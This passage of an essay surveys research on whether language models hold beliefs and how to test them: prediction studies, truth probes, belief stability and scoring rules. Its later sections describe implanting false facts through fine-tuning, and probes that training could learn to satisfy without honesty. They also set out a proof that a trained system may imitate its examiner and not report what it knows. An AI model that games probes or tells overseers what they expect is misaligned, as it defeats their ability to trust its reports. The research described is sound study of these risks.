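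After fitting the constants on some cases, the researchers turned to new ones. They worked out *z* from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, which is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, among pairs of cases the model actually answered differently. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. For the most capable models, it was between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three subjects, while weaker models did much worse.

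The strongest models also tended to switch from "no" to "yes" close to the probability in the instructions. All 16 answers concern the same patient, so a crude score for how ill he sounds could link them, but it wouldn't explain where the models switched. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder could fit the formula on two kinds of question in two subjects and still predict answers to the third kind in the third subject. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

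A model's stated probability also predicted its *z* well. For the best models, predictions from this one answer were over 90% as successful as those Smolin and Wilder made from all the other answers.

These are strong results for interpretationism, although they cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models have beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably take that position, since they never claimed that the outputs were hard to predict.

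### Reasons, pressure and stability

People can often say why they acted on a belief. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four features, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. From 400 training problems per subject, they estimated how much weight a model gave each feature, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems, with 80.4% accuracy. But the feature the model named as most important was the one with the greatest influence, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time.

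In some of these mismatches, the two features had nearly equal weight. In 314 cases where the model named a feature other than the one with the most weight, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the feature with the most weight changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named feature changed it 36.0% of the time. This resembles Davidson's distinction between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak, local kind of belief on this evidence. Together with Smolin and Wilder's results, the evidence suggests that a model's report of how likely something is may be more reliable than its report of why it made a choice.

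Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether models hold on to claims that many other claims depend on. They chose five:

- 2 + 2 = 4;
- the Earth is round;
- evolution is true;
- people landed on the Moon;
- Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Researchers put a sequence of 20 challenges to eight models in October 2025 and to eight successors in February 2026. The challenges offered no evidence against the models' claims. Some appealed to friendship, and others argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything. Every model eventually gave up its claim, the older ones usually within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted the appeals to friendship, but conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training and then gave up the claim.

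Sokol and colleagues' test is easy to fail. They ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of the five. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes might also say she can't be certain the Earth is round, but still plan her travel as if it is. The researchers didn't test people, and they acknowledge that a model may only have been going along with the user. A further test would be to ask the model to plan a flight after it has agreed that the Earth is flat. If it still plans a route round a globe, then on an interpretationist view it probably never changed its mind. Even if it did change its mind, that wouldn't show that it had no belief before.

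Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, treat firmness as a matter of degree. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief P as

the share of the other claims *x* that the model doesn't reject for which Pr(P given *x*) stays above the threshold for belief.

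They estimated these probabilities from the internal states of 12 models, using claims about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model about each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, confidence in the less stable belief moved more on average. The 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, so the support is weaker than the count of 30 suggests.

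The same study bears on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence. In each combination, at most 0.21% of the pairs of claims that Dies and colleagues checked fitted the study's laws of probability exactly, but most pairs needed only small adjustments to fit. Dies and colleagues also warn that a false judgement would be very stable if it resisted all contrary evidence.

### Whose belief it is

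A company can run thousands of conversations at once with the same trained model. If the output in one conversation ends up saying that the Earth is flat, while the outputs in the others still say it is round, it is unclear what has changed its mind. The believer might be the trained model, which now gives inconsistent answers, or each conversation might be a separate believer, in which case they disagree as Anna and Ben do.

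Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters. They had two models reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per subject, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped predict the answers that followed another, but usually less well than evidence from the same piece. So a model's training seems to supply much of what it believes, and the conversation can change those beliefs, as new evidence or further thought changes a person's.

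A third candidate is the persona, a character the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three views the most promising. The first is that the mind is a single running instance of the model, because the network's attention mechanism connects its earlier and later states somewhat as memory connects a person's. The other two identify the mind with a persona, either within one such instance or at the level of the model. If either of these is right, an output in a pirate's voice might express the pirate's belief and not the assistant's. Researchers who want to know what "the model" believes therefore need to specify which of these candidates they mean and test it in the relevant conversations.

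None of these answers makes the shape of the Earth depend on who the believer is.

### Predictable and wrong

If interpretationism is correct, the most capable models have beliefs about things such as a patient's kidneys. If belief requires concepts and intentions of the kind Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, successfully predicting a model's behavior by attributing beliefs to it doesn't settle whether it has any, since this shows only that the model behaves as a believer would. It seems reasonable to speak of beliefs in these cases as long as the word doesn't imply consciousness or human ways of thinking.

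Ben could rightly say that *z* is only a fact about the model. Smolin and Wilder worked it out from the model's answers, without using the patients' diagnoses. Suppose a model gave healthy patients a high probability of kidney disease and sick patients a low one, and based all its decisions on those probabilities. An observer could predict those decisions just as well, but most of the patients the model chose to screen would be healthy. Likewise, Anna's husband could predict that she would take an umbrella because he knew she believed it was raining, and she did take one even though the road was dry.

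## How to test whether what an AI system believes is true

A doctor who doubts a chatbot's claim about her patient's kidneys could ask researchers to examine the model's internal states while it processes the claim, argue with the chatbot to see whether its answer changes, or order a blood test. The first two checks examine the model rather than the patient, so they may reveal only what Frege called taking-to-be-true, in this case whether the model treats the claim as true. A mechanic can learn whether an adding machine is reliable by looking at its gears, and these checks could be useful in the same way, but only if what they detect correlates with truth.

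### Truth probes

When a language model processes a statement, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They take statements they know to be true or false, record the activations for each, and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this standard form:

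probability that the statement is true = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations for the statement, *μ* is the average of these lists over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights that the researchers fit. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The probe gives a probability of 0.92 if the total is 2.5, and 0.08 if it is −2.5.

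Some early probes failed on negations: a probe might classify "Paris is in France" correctly but get "Paris is not in France" wrong. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suspected that such probes had detected "other features that correlate with truth" (quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). They concluded from their own experiments that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements in a way that a weighted sum can pick out.

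*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probes with a classifier that sees only a statement's wording. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, no better than chance. The probes scored 0.97, so they were clearly detecting more than wording. But when the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" statements, the probes for two sizes of model scored 0.07 and 0.55. A score near zero means that the probe got nearly everything backwards, perhaps because it had learned that a sentence is true when the bigger number comes first.

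Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal inside a single model. In its early layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it ranked them correctly. Perhaps the early layers represent only that Paris and France go together, so the probe gives a high rank to "The city of Paris is not in France" as well. The probes were also reliable mainly for facts that a model could recall. They failed when judging a statement required intermediate steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany or checking that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. All four models were small, so larger ones may do better.

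Rewording a statement can also make probes less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that every kind of probe it tested got worse at separating true statements from false ones as their wording looked less like the model's training text, even when the meaning stayed the same. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports less discouraging results in medicine. Switching between formal and informal language had little effect on its probes, though they failed on negations and on questions from a new collection. A doctor could therefore put some trust in a probe on simple medical facts phrased much like its training examples.

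Researchers train probes on subjects such as the locations of cities, where models are mostly right. The true statements in those training sets are therefore nearly the same as the statements the model treats as true, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a probe detects that a statement is true or that the model treats it as true. Telling these apart requires a model that treats a known falsehood as true.

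### Implanted falsehoods

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced such models on purpose. They used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

- events after the model's training data end, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
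- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They implanted each claim by training a model further on machine-written documents that took the claim for granted.

One of the claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that could only repeat this sentence would hardly believe it, so the researchers checked whether the claim affected other tasks. They asked the retrained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Across the 24 claims, models generally used what the researchers had implanted, but less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregiously false. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of how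 likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of these claims, though not the most egregious, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the corresponding truth as false. Implanting the claims had changed the model but not the facts, so this is good evidence that truth probes detect what a model takes to be true.

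The probe gave similar results when the researchers only put the false claim in the model's instructions, without retraining it. Models with such instructions often gave up the claim when challenged. So a probe may also respond to a claim that a model is only going along with for the moment.

The researchers also tried to build a probe that *could* catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and included 20 subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. The probe, which computes a weighted sum, caught most of the falsehoods but failed to distinguish plausible ones from knowledge. It missed every falsehood about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

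Even when such a probe flags a claim as false, the model may still believe it. The machine-written documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have used traces of this difference. The method also requires a set of known falsehoods that the model learned in the same way as the claim being tested, which a doctor worried about one answer doesn't have.

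Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted a single model that would treat any claim as known if it appeared in a certain place in the prompt. They trained small models on documents about as many as 10,000 false claims, placing the relevant claim before each document. In one version, they also rewarded a model for using a claim without mentioning where it came from.

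One test claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A user might ask for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that accounts for climate and altitude. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer towards the "belief rate" if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims outside the training set, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

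The original model's rate is low partly because of how the researchers counted. In a related test, it relied on the claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the source in only 8% of all answers. The test claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, and belief rates were lower on false claims from public collections.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the models by translating activations from the middle layers into the words those activations most favoured. They then measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim. In the retrained model, they were no more prominent for a false claim in the special place than for a true one. Sutradhar and Roger take this to suggest that the retrained model wasn't treating the claim as false internally. That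 seems reasonable, though a model might register falsehood in a way these words don't capture.

They are more cautious about the version they rewarded, because the reward depended on almost exactly what the belief rate measures. They warn that it could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt "without changing how much it believes the fact". Anyone who used a test of belief as a training target and then relied on it as a test would face the same problem.

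### Pressing a model in conversation

People often test a claim by arguing with whoever makes it. Slocum and colleagues argued with their retrained models. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They showed it a text containing the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out real contradictions.

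Most of the implanted claims survived, and some retrained models even generated arguments to persuade their opponent. The egregious claims were more fragile. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a separate experiment with six claims, a model's output discussed both 350°F and 450°F and described 350°F as common advice, but still gave 450°F as the answer.

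Sokol and colleagues had found that models give up true claims, such as that the Earth is round, after a series of challenges that contain no evidence against them. The two studies used different models and challenges, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they show that a model can give up a true claim under pressure and defend a false one against good arguments. So how long a model sticks to a claim in an argument is a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

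Whether a belief survives alongside a model's other beliefs can be a better guide to how firmly the model holds it than to whether it is true. Dies and colleagues measured this stability and found that it was typically 0.88 for claims about where cities are and 0.71 for claims about what medicines treat. How probable a model found a claim on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. A doctor might therefore expect a medical answer to change more easily under questioning than an equally confident answer about where Oslo is, but an answer that doesn't change can still be wrong.

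Sutradhar and Roger's models changed their answers more readily than models trained on a single false claim. In one of their tests, a user asked whether the model was sure and then asserted, without evidence, that authoritative references stated the opposite. Changing the answer was right in this test because the claim was false, but it would have been wrong if the claim had been true and the user had been bluffing. A better challenge would supply evidence about the claim itself, such as the patient's latest blood results.

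### Mistaking a question about belief for a question about fact

Ben, the subjectivist, treats a question about whether it is raining as a question about what somebody believes. Language models often make the opposite mistake. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, since the user has just said so.

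Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the version published a year later, which covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false. So these models could represent someone as holding a false belief, but often failed to do so when that person was the user. This could matter to a psychiatrist, who needs an accurate record of a patient's beliefs, including the false ones.

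*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the test on ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The problem remained, but its size depended on the phrasing. On average, the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones for "I believe", and 50 points more accurate for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

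The models' written reasoning suggests why. When a model checked whether the claim was true, it gave the right answer about the user's false beliefs only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when it reasoned in some other way. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims with ordinary belief verbs rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. So these models could mostly answer the question about what the user believed, but by default they often answered whether the claim was true. The researchers tested only models whose weights are public, and the most capable commercial models may behave differently.

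A related test uses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but a speaker can't sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents her as believing it. She could sensibly say the same about someone else's belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave such sentences to 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Like people, the models generally treated them as less acceptable than ordinary sentences but more acceptable than contradictions.

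The models also accepted such sentences more often when the speaker wasn't asserting anything. Suppose a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin adds "but I don't believe that." This setting raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't.

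But the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by reasoning about Robin. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what it could say in various situations, and separately which situations a speaker might be in when she said a given sentence. The answers didn't match, because a model would attribute the puzzling sentence to a speaker in a situation where it had answered that it would not use that sentence. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. So a model can distinguish truth from belief correctly in an example because it has learned what philosophers say about that example, and still fail to distinguish them when a user says what she vaguely remembers.

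### Scoring answers and forecasts

The simplest way to check whether a model's claims are true is to compare them with the facts. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, newer models correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. Older models scored 84.8% and 71.5%. Their lower score on false statements suggests that they were too ready to accept statements as true.

These percentages don't show whether a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. To test that, researchers also need its confidence in each answer. Suppose a chatbot gives each of 200 patients a 10% chance of kidney disease. If its confidence is well calibrated, about 20 of them will have the disease. If 60 do, its confidence is badly calibrated, and a doctor following its advice has been screening too few people, even if that advice was consistent with its figures.

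Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability is a good guide to *z*, the hidden number behind its decisions. They also used the real outcomes to check whether the decisions contained information about the patients that *z* had missed, and for capable models they usually found little. But *z* could still be too high or too low, so the doctor has to compare the stated probabilities with later diagnoses, for instance by calculating a Brier score.

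Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and evaluation reward language models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

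Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 3 right. A test that counts only correct answers ranks the second model higher, by 73 to 70, even though the second gave 27 false answers and the first gave none.

A different scoring rule removes this incentive. Suppose the examiners want an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident. They can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is then

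*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 30% sure of a drug's dose can expect to lose 1.8 points by answering, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

Under the usual grading rule, a model with 30% confidence and a model with 99% confidence have the same reason to give a flat answer, so the answer alone is little evidence of what either takes to be true. If the examiners ask for a probability and use a proper scoring rule, a guess does no harm, because the model can report that it is guessing.

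Another drawback of questions with well-known answers is that a model may get them right because the answers were in its training text, which doesn't show how well it would judge something new. Smolin and Wilder's models had to predict the results of survey experiments, but any results published before training ended might have been in that text. Forecasts avoid this problem, because the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet can't be in the training text. Researchers need to record a model's probabilities for many such events, because one success may be luck, and they should check that the model does better than someone like Dora, who knows only how often it rains.

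A false belief about the past passed the other tests, but it is less likely to pass this kind. Someone could follow the retrained model's advice to bake cakes at 450°F, predict how they would turn out, and then check the result.

### Training on questions the examiner can check

Advanced systems may know things that their developers don't. Developers would like to reward such a system for reporting what it knows, but they can reward only answers that they are able to check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study whether honesty learned on those answers will carry over to the rest. They first distinguish two properties of an answer *y* to a question about the value of *Y*:

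- the answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*;
- the answer is honest if, given what the system has observed, its own model of the world makes no other value of *Y* more probable than *y*.

Suppose a system reads the day's temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and a user asks whether the sun was shining. The system says yes because it considers sunshine 70% likely. Its answer is honest, but it is also untruthful if the day was cloudy. By the same definitions, a retrained model that recommends 450°F for a cake may be honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information about its environment, but many systems won't meet those conditions.

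Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether computer code is correct. She chooses only examples simple enough for her to judge without error, and rewards every correct answer. The system might learn either of two policies:

- report whether the code is correct;
- report whether the engineer would think it is correct.

Both policies get full marks throughout training. They differ only later, when someone gives the system code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system that follows the second policy will call the code correct even if its own model of the world makes a flaw more likely.

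Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk is general. If training does not favor one system over another when both perform equally well on the training questions, it may produce a system that imitates the examiner. This can happen even if the examiner never made a mistake in training, as long as the examiner would be wrong in some other situation. If the examiner does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that earns the highest possible reward will imitate the examiner, mistakes included.

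The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the examiner's best guess about each answer. It also assumes that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that their questions have unambiguous meanings, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. Some of these assumptions make the developers' task easier, since a system with very different concepts would probably be harder to question. Friedl and colleagues also consider only questions about the values of variables, not questions about what causes what.

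Despite the word "impossibility" in the title, the theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty and doesn't show how likely a dishonest system is. Reporting what is correct might be simpler to learn than accurately imitating one engineer, and training might favour it for that reason. The theorem also doesn't rule out training that rewards the two policies differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on rewarding a system according to its internal states as well as its answers. But Sutradhar and Roger's warning would then apply, because if a probe helps to decide the reward, training might produce a system that satisfies the probe without being honest.

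### Claims that nobody can score

Some claims that nobody can check today will become checkable. Astronomers first inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. If a model made a comparable claim, its developers could record it and check it once the evidence became available.

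Testers may never learn whether Socrates sneezed on his last night. If a model is usually right about questions that new documents later settle, that is some reason to trust its answer about Socrates, as it would be for a human historian. But the model may have learned to say either what happened or what historians would accept, and nobody could tell which it was doing on a question where no document will ever turn up.

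Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts for an AI system to be truthful about. Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that gives the actual value of a variable, so a developer who applies this definition to "It is wrong to eat animals" assumes that the claim has such a value. A truth probe doesn't settle the matter. If researchers train one on statements about cities and medicines, apply it to this claim, and get 0.9, they have learned at most that the model represents the claim much as it represents statements it takes to be true. Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual claims and note that their results may not extend to beliefs about what people ought to do.

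People can still examine a model's answers about such claims. Clara could ask a chatbot about eating animals once as a vegetarian and once as a farmer. If it agreed with her both times, she would have a reason to disregard both answers. She could also ask for its reasons, and a biologist could help her check any factual ones, such as a claim that fish feel pain.
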